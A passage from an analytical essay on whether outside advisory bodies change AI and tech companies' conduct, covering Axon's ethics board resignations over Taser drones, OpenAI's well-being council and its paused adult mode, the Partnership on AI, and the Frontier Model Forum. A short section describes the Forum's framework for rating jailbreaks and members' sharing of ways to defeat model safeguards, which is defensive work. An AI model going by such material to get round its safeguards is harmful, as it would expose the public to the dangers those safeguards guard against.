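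Axon agreed on the day the report came out, according to the Policing Project's *Responding to call from ethics board, leading producer of police body cameras* (2019). Its chief executive, Rick Smith, used more limited wording in remarks quoted by Complex. He said that, "consistent with the board's recommendation", Axon would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time". This covered only the cameras and left Axon free to reverse the decision.

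The decision also required Axon to give up little in the short run. It had told the board that none of its staff were working on face matching for a product, and the cameras' batteries could not have powered continuous scanning through an officer's shift. Axon could continue its research on detecting faces, which it used to help police blur them in footage before release, and the board strongly supported that work. Smith credited the board with the decision, and it probably did influence him, but the forty outside groups had also demanded a ban on real-time face recognition in body cameras more than a year earlier.

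Axon also trained its employees on implicit bias, as board members had suggested during a discussion of biased algorithms. The board had argued that Axon's real customers were the communities that the police serve. Axon hired a vice president for community impact and created a coalition of community leaders, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board 2020 End of Year Report*. Members also worried that the Axon Citizen service might not protect people who used it to submit evidence of police misconduct, or keep them anonymous. Axon disconnected the feature, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work*.

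Most of these claims come from the board or its staff, who had an interest in showing that their work mattered. But the nine members who resigned in 2022 repeated several of them in an otherwise damning letter, when they had little reason to flatter Axon. They also said that the company had withdrawn a tool for collecting data from social media and had promoted legislation on licence-plate readers, the subject of the board's second report.

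### Taser drones and the resignations

In 2021, Axon told its ethics board about Project ION, a Taser that police could attach to drones and other robots. The members studied it for more than a year. According to The Record, they drew up a possible pilot but advised against it because they thought police could easily abuse the weapon. The pilot would have let police use the drone only where it might spare them from firing a gun. In May 2022, the board voted 8–4 against even this limited pilot. Knowing that Axon might proceed anyway, it also specified the controls a responsible pilot would need and began writing a public report.

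On 24 May, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, Smith announced that Axon was starting to develop Taser drones to stop such attacks. *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings* (Barrett, 2022) describes a concept video in which the drones sit in school ceilings until a teacher presses a panic button and a trained pilot takes control. The plan also included live-streaming surveillance cameras. The board had never evaluated drones in schools, and it had warned Axon for years against real-time, persistent surveillance.

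Some members learned of the announcement early enough to object, but too late for the board to deliberate. In The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, Friedman, who chaired the board, said he had "begged" Smith not to go public without the consultation that the operating principles required. The first principle promised the board a discussion when Axon was "considering" a risky technology. The school plan had certainly reached that stage, even if Axon could perhaps have replied that it was announcing the start of development, not launching a product.

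Nine members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (6 June 2022), they wrote that they had always understood their role to be advisory and had seen Axon reject their advice before. But they could not accept that Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them and rushed ahead with armed drones and mass surveillance. Many of them also felt that the company was exploiting the shootings in Uvalde and Buffalo.

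Axon's board had eleven members in June 2019 and twelve by the time of the resignations, so accounts that say nine of eleven resigned combine figures from different years. A membership of twelve also matches the 8–4 vote against the pilot. If the same twelve people were on the board in May and June, at least one of the nine who left had supported the pilot. That person would have been willing to test a Taser drone under strict limits but objected to how Axon had behaved, or perhaps to its new plans for using the drones.

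### Whether the resignations stopped the project

Axon paused the project within four days of announcing it. Barrett dates the pause to Sunday 5 June, the day before the nine published their statement, while MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* dates it to the Monday. Either way, Smith knew about at least some of the resignations when he issued his statement on the pause, because it mentions that some members had chosen to withdraw.

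This doesn't prove that the resignations changed Smith's mind. The board's vote in May had not stopped Axon, so advice alone was not enough. But within a few days of 2 June, the plan became public, the board criticised it openly and members quit, so the effect of the resignations can't be isolated. Smith said that the discussion after his announcement had given Axon a deeper appreciation of the issues, and he called the departures unfortunate. A chief executive has reason to prefer that explanation, because admitting that resignations had worked would encourage more of them.

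The resignations and the wider outcry probably reinforced each other. Critics of the drones could point out that most of Axon's own ethics advisers had lost faith in the company. Without the outcry, Axon might have quietly replaced the nine advisers and carried on.

Axon also gave up fairly little by pausing. Friedman told MPR News that, even on Axon's most optimistic timetable, it would be a couple of years before the company had anything to show. A product that was already earning money might well have survived the same protest. Axon did not cancel the drone, and by April 2023 it was again describing "less-lethal robotic payloads" as something to explore in the longer term.

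### After the board

The former members continued to oppose the drone, and in January 2023 they released a report with the Policing Project explaining why they had voted against it. They warned that operating a weapon through a screen could dehumanise the people it targets and lead police to use force more often. They recommended thresholds for accuracy and safety, approval by local lawmakers, and a rule that a human must always decide whether to use force. Ryan Calo, a law professor and one of the nine, told The Markup that ethics was good but "law needs to be a backstop".

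A shareholder, the Jubitz Family Foundation, proposed that Axon stop developing the drones. Axon replied that police could have used a less-lethal drone instead of lethal force in 57% of the fatal police shootings in a Washington Post dataset. When The Markup asked about this figure, Axon did not share the analysis behind it. In a statement that The Markup added to its article in September 2023, Axon said it was still exploring the concept and had no product for sale.

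Axon kept expanding in drones. In July 2023 it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian company that makes drones and ground robots, some of which can distract people with a noise as loud as a rifle. Axon had been selling Skydio's drones since March 2021, according to Police1's *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police*, and it expanded that partnership in June 2024. In November 2026 it announced that it would invest another $1.2 billion in Skydio, which would raise its stake to about 37%, as reported in CNA's *Axon invests $1.2 billion more in drone maker Skydio* (2026). Police send these drones ahead of officers to give them an early view of a scene. In its announcement of the deal, Axon discussed response times and de-escalation and did not mention arming the drones. The resignations therefore did not keep Axon out of police drones, although there is no sign in that announcement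 that it has brought the Taser version to market.

Axon replaced the board in September 2022 with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders, which advises on "a limited number of products per year". The shareholder proposal objected that the council had also replaced the community coalition, which the resigning members had counted among their achievements. In 2023, The Markup found that an Axon executive vice president led the council and that the company's website had neither the council's operating principles nor any public reports from it. The old board's reports were also gone from the site.

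In October 2026, Axon still described the council as "independent" and said that its continuing input helped shape the company's approach (Axon, 2026). That description would be hard to reconcile with the 2023 arrangement, though Axon may have changed the arrangement since. When The Markup asked in 2023 whether the council was advising on armed drones, Axon did not answer directly.

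## OpenAI's well-being council and the plan for erotic chats

Unlike Axon's first ethics board, OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI apparently has not published much of its advice. Outsiders know of its one reported clash with the company only because people talked to the press. In January 2026 the members reportedly objected, unanimously, to a plan to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI intended to go ahead anyway, but in March it put the plan on hold indefinitely. It had several other reasons to stop, so the pause doesn't show that the council's advice worked.

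### Eight experts and a promise of erotica

OpenAI introduced the council on 14 October 2025, the week after its first meeting. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists eight members. David Bickham of Boston Children's Hospital studies young people's use of social media, and Mathilde Cerioli of the non-profit everyone.AI studies how AI affects children's development. Munmun De Choudhury of Georgia Tech and David Mohr of Northwestern University both work on technology and mental health. Tracy Dennis-Tiwary, a psychologist at Hunter College, co-founded a company that makes therapeutic games. Robert Ross began his career as a paediatrician and later ran a Californian health foundation. The other two are Sara Johansen of Stanford and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford.

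The council's members were to check in regularly with OpenAI and discuss subjects such as how ChatGPT should behave in sensitive situations. OpenAI promised to share what came out of this work, but it did not commit to publishing the council's advice or replying to it. It also kept responsibility for every decision. A different body, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, has the power to delay a launch on safety grounds.

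The council was better suited to questions about teenagers and screens than to the plan for erotic chats that it soon faced. None of the six biographies still in OpenAI's announcement mentions suicide prevention or sexuality as a speciality, although the company had been sued in 2025 by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, over his suicide. OpenAI could take clinical questions to a separate network of physicians, which includes psychiatrists. But it had chosen all the council's members itself, and none of them represented users or bereaved families.

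Hours after OpenAI presented the council, chief executive Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica. He gave his staff no warning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Altman said OpenAI was confident it could keep sexually explicit conversations away from minors and wanted to "treat adult users like adults", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). OpenAI first planned to launch the feature, later known as "adult mode", in December 2025.

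It is unclear whether the council discussed the plan at its first meeting. If it did not, OpenAI publicly committed to the plan before asking its advisers, who had already let the company use their names.

### The objection in January

By the time OpenAI briefed the council in January 2026, it had moved the launch to the first quarter of the year. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that the members opposed the launch, arguing that erotic chats could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access them. One member mentioned users who had taken their own lives after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, and warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

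The Decoder calls the council's response a vote in one place and pushback in another, while Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* describes a unanimous warning. The council may therefore not have held a formal vote like the one Axon's board held. OpenAI had already told the members that it meant to proceed despite their concerns, so they probably could not stop the launch, though they could still hope to influence how OpenAI carried it out.

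The two objections need different remedies. OpenAI could keep more minors out with a better age check or by asking for identity documents, but neither would help an adult who comes to depend on an erotic chatbot. To answer that objection, OpenAI would have to drop the feature, redesign it to discourage attachment, or find evidence that such dependence is rare. The council's prediction is plausible, but the press accounts mention no study of how often erotic chats lead to dependence.

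Altman defended the feature on the grounds that adults should be free to choose, and wrote that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world". According to the Journal, he also suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue. The Next Web points out that smaller companies, which attract less scrutiny, already sell AI-generated adult content. People whom ChatGPT turns away may therefore go to services with weaker safeguards. How well this answers the council's objections depends on how many people would use erotic chat only because ChatGPT offered it. More than 900 million people were using ChatGPT every week by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and many of them would presumably never have looked for a specialist service.

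### Telling adults from minors

OpenAI planned to rely on software that estimates a user's age. The Indian Express' *Why ChatGPT is launching a teen version with stronger safeguards* (2026) lists signals it used by August 2026, including how and when someone uses an account, what they talk about, and how long the account has existed. According to the Journal, the system at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. Around 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week, so at that rate it would misclassify about 12 million of them. Not all of them would seek out erotica, and OpenAI may have improved the system since.

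The Next Web gives an error rate of about 10% and applies it to all users, which is a different measure. The software can take a minor for an adult or an adult for a minor, and OpenAI can usually make one mistake rarer by accepting more of the other. An error rate of 10% across 900 million users would mean 90 million misjudged users, most of them adults taken for minors. The 12 million misjudged minors would make up only about 1.3% of all users, so the overall error rate could be low even if the rate among minors, the group that matters here, were high.

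OpenAI told the Journal that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would be foolproof. The council had warned that minors would get in, and OpenAI was in effect agreeing that some would, though its response may be a fair defence of its engineers. Better age prediction would not solve the whole problem, since a teenager can borrow a parent's account.

### Two delays and two explanations

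OpenAI postponed the launch again in early March 2026, saying that it wanted to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users" but that the feature was still coming. The Journal's report on the council appeared later that month. On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had put the feature on hold indefinitely. OpenAI confirmed the hold to the newspaper, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). It now said it wanted long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments before deciding on the product.

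OpenAI has confirmed the plan and the hold, and has given its own reasons. The council's objection and the "suicide coach" remark come from unnamed sources who spoke to the Journal, and the investors' doubts come from unnamed sources who spoke to the Financial Times. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* notes that the Financial Times also reported internal discussions about scrapping the project entirely. These reports may well be accurate, and OpenAI's reply about its age prediction did not dispute the 12% figure, according to Engadget. But people who leak a disagreement often want to affect its outcome, and a source who opposed the feature would have had reason to stress that the council was unanimous.

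OpenAI's second explanation is the best public evidence that the council had an effect. It closely matches the members' worry about dependence, which was missing from the reason OpenAI gave three weeks earlier. However, OpenAI's employees had raised the same worry. A company may also find it easier to say it needs more research than to admit its investors see little profit in the idea.

### Other reasons to stop

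Some OpenAI employees asked how an erotic chatbot served the company's mission of building AI that benefits humanity. Others warned that people might use it compulsively, drift towards more extreme content, or replace real relationships with chats. OpenAI, like Google in 2019, could ignore its advisers more easily than its staff.

Two people told the Financial Times that some investors also questioned why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". The Next Web suggests that this may have been the decisive objection, though the newspaper's sources do not seem to have claimed that.

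The feature was also hard to build. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and engineers now had to make them produce it reliably. Models trained on data that included such content also generated illegal scenarios, including incest and bestiality, which the engineers struggled to filter out. These problems could have delayed the launch even if everyone at OpenAI had supported the feature.

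By March, OpenAI also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and it listed them among the top risks to its business in a document for investors that same week. A California court had recently brought a number of mental-health cases together in a single proceeding, and OpenAI reported in February that lawyers intended to file more. The council's warning may have mattered for such lawsuits whether or not it persuaded anyone, because once OpenAI's own advisers had linked the feature to suicide, the company could hardly claim later that nobody had foreseen the danger.

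OpenAI was also shifting its strategy towards business software, autonomous agents and robotics. Two days before the Financial Times report, it announced that it would shut down Sora, its video generator, which used a great deal of computing power for the revenue it earned. Disney's planned $1 billion investment collapsed as a result. There is no sign that the council had asked OpenAI to close Sora, so a general retreat from consumer experiments could explain both that decision and the one on erotic chats.

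### What would show that the advice mattered

The hold by itself proves little about the council's influence, because other pressures might have stopped the feature anyway. Suppose an observer starts with two equally likely explanations. Either the council's objection was enough to stop the feature, or it had no effect and the other pressures had a probability p of stopping it. After the hold, Bayes' rule gives the first explanation a probability of 1/(1 + p). The observer's confidence in the council's influence therefore rises from 50% to 83% if the other pressures had a 20% chance of stopping the feature, but only to about 56% if they had an 80% chance. These numbers are invented, but the second case looks closer to the truth because OpenAI faced so many pressures.

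OpenAI heard the council's objection in January and was still promising the feature in early March, so the objection was evidently not enough on its own to stop it.

The council's advice may still have been one cause among several. The usual test, asking whether OpenAI would have stopped without the advice, works badly when several causes were each sufficient. If the investors, the lawsuits and the technical trouble would each have been enough, removing any one of them would change nothing, and the test would wrongly imply that none of them mattered. It is more useful to ask what the advice added. It might have made OpenAI stop sooner, given employees and investors a better argument, or shaped the conditions for bringing the feature back.

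Internal records from January to March would be the best evidence of this. They might show an executive citing the council when postponing the launch, or an employee quoting its warning in a meeting. The litigation in California might make such records public. It would also help to know when OpenAI decided to limit the feature to text, with no explicit images, audio or video. If it decided this after hearing the objection, the council may have won a partial concession, but if it decided earlier, the members objected even to the milder version.

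The council's advice may also have influenced OpenAI through the press. The Journal's story made the council's warning public shortly before OpenAI announced the hold, and the story could have alarmed investors who had never heard of the January meeting. If so, OpenAI's own process for taking advice would deserve little credit for the council's influence. Axon, too, paused only after its advisers' opposition became public.

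A clearer test may come if the other obstacles disappear, with better age checks, working filters and investors who see a profit in the feature. If OpenAI still waits for good evidence on emotional attachment and bases its decision on it, the council's concern will have constrained the company. If it launches without publishing any such research, its March explanation will look like an excuse.

### The feature and the council since the hold

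OpenAI has not launched the feature or announced that it is cancelled. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September that the feature still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content.

In August OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, which it applies automatically to anyone it estimates to be under 18. Under OpenAI's rules, this version blocks romantic and sexual role play, and it should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. These rules address both of the council's concerns, but only for minors. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) credits "expert input" and does not mention the council. The release does not show that OpenAI has given up on erotica, because an adult mode would also need to sort users by age.

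The council kept working with OpenAI after the dispute. OpenAI credits the council, among others, with informing Trusted Contact, a feature it began rolling out in May. An adult user can nominate a friend or relative, whom OpenAI may alert if its software and then a human reviewer conclude that the user could be at serious risk of self-harm. The alert does not include the conversation. Speaking as a council member, De Choudhury praised the feature in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). As with the parental controls, OpenAI is the only source for the council's contribution, and it did not have to give up a product to follow the advice.

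No member has publicly resigned, as far as is known. But by June 2026 OpenAI had removed Johansen and Przybylski from the member list in the council's founding announcement, which still carried its original date and gave no reason for the change. Engadget had counted eight members in March, but may have taken the number from the original list. The two may have left over the erotica plan or for unrelated reasons. If they left in protest, they did so quietly and gave up the chance to put the kind of public pressure on OpenAI that the nine people who resigned from Axon's board had put on Axon.

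## The Partnership on AI and the departure of Access Now

Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020 after about a year as a member, and published its resignation letter. Unlike the councils at Google, Axon and OpenAI, the Partnership does not belong to a single company, and campaigners sit on its board alongside the companies they criticise. Access Now left because it did not think this arrangement had changed how the companies behaved.

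### Who governs and pays for the Partnership

Google, DeepMind, Facebook, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI in September 2016. Apple refused to join at first but did so a few months later. These companies provided the initial grants, according to the Partnership's *Transparency and Governance*. Six directors from civil society, universities and philanthropy joined six from the companies on the board. Associations Now's *Partnership AI Welcomes New Members Including 14 Nonprofits* (2017) reported that another 14 non-profits had become members by May 2017, including Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF).

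The Partnership's bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profits. The board admits new members and approves the overall research strategy but does not decide what individual projects conclude. The Partnership says this keeps directors from dictating findings, even when the findings would hurt the founding companies' profits. It also prevents the non-profit directors from using their half of the votes to push through a recommendation the companies dislike.

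Each company in the Partnership on AI makes an annual contribution, which it may not earmark for a particular project. A company therefore can't withhold its money from one report it dislikes, but it can stop giving altogether. Companies supplied 53% of revenue and philanthropy 47%, according to the Partnership's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026) lists total revenue of about $9.0 million in 2024, up from $6.5 million in 2023, when the Partnership spent roughly $1.5 million more than it took in.

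### From discussion to guidance

The Partnership planned from early on to develop best practices through working groups, each on a topic or sector, according to the Centre for Internet & Society's *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course*. It had 128 partners in 16 countries by the end of 2024. Its staff bring some partners together, often with outside experts, and write up the results of their discussions.

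The Partnership on AI took about a year to develop its framework for synthetic media, meaning images, sound and video that AI has generated or altered. Start-ups, social media platforms, news organisations, advocacy groups and academics contributed, and members of the public sent in comments. For its work on openly released AI models, the Partnership and the software platform GitHub held a workshop for more than 50 experts. The Partnership then mapped the chain of organisations involved with such models and the points at which those organisations could make the models safer.

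Outsiders see the result of this process but little of the bargaining. The Partnership names its members, but VentureBeat (2020) found that it rarely disclosed which of them contributed to a policy paper. Readers can't tell whether a campaign group asked for a stricter rule or which company objected.

### What Access Now hoped for

When Access Now joined the Partnership on AI, it said that ethical principles could only be a first step and that new, binding safeguards had to follow. It wanted to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for harms to human rights. Fanny Hidvegi, a member of its staff, was already on the European Union's expert group on AI, and the organisation hoped to continue that work on a broader scale.

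In its announcement, Access Now described the Partnership's purpose as formulating best practices, improving public understanding of AI and providing a platform for discussion. The Partnership had not offered to enforce anything, so Access Now was hoping for more than had been promised, although it may have expected discussion to lead the companies to firmer commitments.

### The resignation letter

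Access Now began its letter by saying it had learned from its peers and valued the chance to meet them. Its first complaint was that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership. It gave no examples, and non-profit and civic groups still made up more than half of the members, so the complaint must have been about influence rather than number of members.

Access Now wrote that it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitude or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically. This is one member's judgement after one year, and Access Now could have missed some changes inside companies. But a campaign group that has sat in the meetings is well placed to notice whether companies have started asking for its views.

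The letter's third point was that the Partnership's members disagreed too much for its publications to align with Access Now's positions. Access Now wanted companies to assess the effects of their systems on human rights, and it wanted red lines that they could not cross. It rejected approaches based on ethics, on weighing risks, or on "sandboxing", in which companies try out a technology under special supervision. In particular, it was campaigning for an outright ban on face recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance.

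Access Now also thought that it could achieve more elsewhere. Governments were becoming more willing to ban face recognition, so its time was better spent campaigning for legislation. In the earlier stay-or-leave model, its estimate of the chance of uptake had fallen and the value of campaigning outside had risen. Either change alone could have made it leave.

### Why agreement stops short of a ban

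A body that seeks agreement between companies and their critics can usually go only as far as the companies will accept, so its talks can produce stricter guidance on face recognition without ever leading to a ban. On a hypothetical scale, 0 means no limits on the technology, 10 means a ban, and current practice is at 1. A company that sells the technology and would ideally like limits of 3 will accept any proposal up to 5, because 5 is no further from its ideal than current practice is. A campaigner who wants a ban also prefers 5 to 1, so the two can agree on 5. They can't agree on 10 unless the company's ideal rises to at least 5.5.

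A group campaigning for a ban may lose by agreeing to guidance if legislators treat it as a reason to wait. The same guidance could be a clear gain for a group that wants better practice and isn't seeking a ban.

The Partnership sometimes opposes a use of AI. It opposed algorithms in pretrial risk assessments, which courts use to decide whether to release a defendant before trial. According to VentureBeat, it also opposed algorithms that the US Bureau of Prisons used in 2020 to choose prisoners for early release. It published an educational resource on face recognition for policymakers and the public but took no position on whether anyone should use the technology. Amazon and Microsoft, both members, were among the best-known vendors of face recognition, so a ban would probably have cost them more than the stand on pretrial tools did.

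Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director at the time, gave a different explanation. She told VentureBeat that the Partnership judged case by case where it could have the most impact, and that it was not always in the best position to take a stance. Its role in such debates was to supply evidence and get its members talking to one another. This is a reasonable division of labour if other organisations are campaigning for the ban, as several of its members were. But it also lets the Partnership avoid the questions on which its largest funders have the most to lose.

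Outside pressure seems to have moved the vendors faster. In June 2020, during mass protests over racism and policing in the United States, Amazon and Microsoft announced that they would temporarily stop selling face recognition to police. This went further than anything the Partnership had asked for, though it fell short of what Access Now wanted.

### The reply, and the members who stayed

Lyons answered that changing an industry takes time. She told VentureBeat that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years and that she could already see incremental changes in companies' choices. She cited Facebook's and Microsoft's participation in a deepfake detection challenge that the Partnership oversaw. She also mentioned its work on fairness and transparency but declined to name the companies this work had influenced. A company commits to little by joining a technical competition,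 and outsiders cannot check changes at companies she would not name. Her evidence therefore does little to answer Access Now, though her point about time was fair.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Amnesty International and the EFF were still members when Access Now left. All three had led or supported bans on face recognition, so membership evidently did not stop an organisation from campaigning for one. Such a group could have reason to stay if it kept useful contacts inside the companies and could still criticise them publicly.

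The ACLU has also helped to govern the Partnership. It was among the members whose arrival in early 2017 balanced the board between companies and non-profits, according to a Partnership statement quoted by Associations Now. Esha Bhandari, a member of the ACLU's staff, became a director in 2024. Directors can vote on the Partnership's strategy, which Access Now could not do as an ordinary member. But the partners listed in the Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) do not include Amnesty or the EFF, which had left a similar, older body, the Global Network Initiative, in 2013. The list does not explain their absence, and neither organisation necessarily left in protest.

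Some newer members seem to want the discussion and guidance that the Partnership can readily provide. South Korea's AI safety institute said it looked forward to contributing its experience and learning from its peers, and the Chinese organisation Concordia AI hoped to increase its impact through the Partnership's community. The Partnership will tend to keep members who value these things, so its membership can grow even if organisations that want binding rules give up on it.

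### Which outputs companies have used

The best evidence of uptake comes from the synthetic media framework, which the Partnership launched in February 2023. The framework's supporters have to write a case study of how they apply it. The Partnership had published 16 of these by the end of 2024, including ones from OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Adobe and TikTok, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025). Google's followed in a final round in 2025. This partly meets what Access Now wanted, because the companies have to explain publicly what they do.

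However, a company writing a case study can choose a flattering example or describe something it would have done anyway. In the Partnership's report for 2024, an OpenAI policy manager calls the framework "beneficial" for working out shared responses to AI's challenges, but does not name anything OpenAI changed because of it. To show that the framework affected a company's practice, a case study would need to describe that practice before the company signed up, the advice it followed and what it did differently afterwards.

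The evidence is thinner for the Partnership's guidance on the safe deployment of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses. The Partnership released the guidance for public comment in 2023 and meant its recommendations to adapt as models' abilities and uses change. It followed up in 2025 with a progress report on how developers document their models' effects after release. A report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) cited that work. Several other US agencies, including the Department of Labor and the telecommunications agency NTIA, had cited Partnership publications in 2024.

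Such citations show that officials found the work useful, and guidance can reach developers indirectly if an agency builds on it. But the Partnership's annual reports for 2024 and 2025 name no developer that delayed, restricted or redesigned a model because of the guidance.

The Partnership announced a third output, the AI Incident Database, in November 2020. It is a systematic collection of cases in which AI systems caused safety, fairness or other problems in the real world. A separate non-profit took it over in 2022. Anyone can use it to learn from past failures, without the companies first having to agree on a policy. It may be one of the Partnership's most useful contributions, but it does not show that member companies changed their conduct. The database appeared only a month after Access Now resigned, so it is unlikely to have been a response to the letter.

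### Baidu leaves over cost

The Chinese search company Baidu also left in 2020, about two years after becoming the Partnership's first Chinese member. It reportedly cited the cost of membership and recent financial pressures (Knight, *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties*). Relations between the United States and China were worsening, which made cooperation on AI harder. These tensions may have made membership seem less worth the fee, but Baidu did not give them as a reason for leaving.

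Baidu also avoided criticising the Partnership, saying in a statement quoted by IndiaAI that it shared the organisation's vision and was discussing renewing its membership. Baidu is not among the partners listed for 2025, so the talks do not seem to have led to a lasting return.

When a company leaves, the Partnership loses an annual contribution and a possible way to change that company's practice. Access Now's departure removed a critic, and the presence of critics makes the Partnership's guidance more credible than a document the companies had written alone. Baidu's explanation for leaving did not rule out that the Partnership was worth joining for anyone who could afford it, but Access Now had concluded that membership was not worth the time of an organisation with its aims.

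### The Partnership in 2025 and 2026

The Partnership on AI had more than 150 partners by July 2026, according to its press release. Its 2025 partner list includes OpenAI, Google, DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, but not Anthropic, although Anthropic belongs to the companies' own Frontier Model Forum. In 2025 a director of AI research at Apple chaired the Partnership's board. It was still receiving philanthropic money, including $500,000 from the funding collaborative Humanity AI in May 2026 (Partnership on AI, 2026).

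The Partnership's recent work on advanced AI has focused on agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. In 2025 it published three reports on their capabilities and the problems of governing them across borders. In September 2026 its chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, called for stronger independent evaluation of AI systems and a scientific panel backed by the United Nations. In GZERO Media's *How AI safety must evolve as agentic AI advances* (2026), she says that many of the right questions about safety already have answers and that the challenge is to put them into practice. Independent evaluation could expose a developer's failures, so her request is more demanding than a call for dialogue, though she was addressing governments as well as companies.

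There is little sign that Access Now's resignation changed the Partnership. Lyons left within months, and the organisation began renewing its strategic plan in consultation with its partners. But in her letter in the *Partnership on AI 2020 Annual Report*, Finlay thanked Lyons and singled out "consensus-building, alignment, and collaboration" as the year's successes, and the published part of the letter does not mention Access Now. The Partnership's later annual reports include guidance on involving people affected by AI, but no call for a ban on biometric surveillance.

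A project the Partnership announced in July 2026 comes closer to addressing Access Now's complaint about companies' conduct. Finlay said the field of responsible AI "does not lack principles" but lacks proof of good practice. The Partnership is therefore building a Global AI Progress Hub, where organisations will record what they have done and its effects. It also plans an independent annual report based on those records. The Partnership does not connect the project with Access Now, which had left nearly six years earlier.

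The hub will depend on organisations agreeing to contribute. The Partnership named BBC StoryWorks and a programme at the think tank New America as early contributors, neither of which develops frontier models. The hub will open to the public in spring 2027. Developers such as OpenAI and Google would help to answer Access Now's complaint if they submitted records that outsiders could check, including cases in which they had rejected advice.

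## The Frontier Model Forum and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The Frontier Model Forum admits only companies, so it does not have to reconcile their views with those of campaigners. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning a second body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It would certify auditors and write rules for reporting incidents, and it might also test models itself.

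### Who runs the Forum

In addition to technical ability, the Frontier Model Forum's membership criteria require a company to publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and to publish guidelines for assessing and reducing those risks. The company must also have a review process that could delay or suspend a release, support outside evaluations, and commit to at least three years of funding. The criteria do not cover whether the company has ever stopped a release.

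The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) names the six directors on the Forum's board, one from each member company, and most of them worked on policy or public affairs. The founders had also planned to involve outsiders, and in 2023 they promised an advisory board "drawing from a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", according to the Forum's *Our purpose*. The annual report, published more than two years later, does not mention one. The Forum has consulted outside experts in other ways, but no critic appears to have a permanent role in setting its priorities.

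Members' fees fund the Forum, which had revenue of $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. That is enough for a small staff to organise meetings and write reports, but not for large-scale testing of frontier models.

### What the members produce and share

The Forum has published technical reports on assessing dangerous capabilities, classifying and reducing risks, and arranging third-party assessments. A March 2025 brief from the Forum divides the results of biological safety tests into those that companies should publish, those they should show only to trusted experts, and those they should keep private. The Forum describes this division as the preliminary thinking of its member firms, which also run the tests.

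More recently, the Frontier Model Forum has produced a system for rating jailbreaks, which are reproducible techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. Under the system, described in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, assessors score a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how wide a range of abilities it unlocks, and how easy it is to use and to discover. A jailbreak that produces textbook material would presumably rate low even if anyone could use it. The Forum plans to check whether different assessors reach similar ratings, which matters because an outsider can hold a company to a standard only if both would apply it the same way.

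Executives from five members praised the framework in the announcement. No one from Meta did, although that doesn't prove Meta objected. Anyone may send comments until 21 December 2026, and the Forum will review them "in consultation with our members". The Forum does not promise in the announcement to publish the comments or explain why it rejected any.

In March 2025 the members also signed a voluntary agreement to share information about ways to defeat safeguards, attempts to steal or tamper with models, and dangerous capabilities such as helping to make biological weapons. By February 2026 they had exchanged information of all these kinds, including collections of jailbreaks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The update doesn't include the number of warnings or an example of a fix. Still, members have probably acted on some of the information, because a company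 that hears of a new jailbreak can try it on its own models and repair the flaw without giving anything up.

The Forum's founding mandate also covered sharing information with governments and other interested parties, but the Forum plans to extend the agreement to other frontier AI companies first. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes voluntary briefings for governments, "shaped by mutual agreement about what is useful to share". Officials at these briefings would learn only what the developer had agreed to disclose, whereas a right of access would let them ask for the rest.

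Forum membership doesn't seem to make companies unusually open with the public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, put the five Forum members it covered in the middle of its ranking. It attributes this to the companies wanting to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but having little incentive to lead.

### Critics as grantees and guests

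The AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme set up in late 2023, gives money to recipients outside the Forum. The Forum's four founding companies contributed, along with the investor Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, and the Packard and McGovern foundations. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025.

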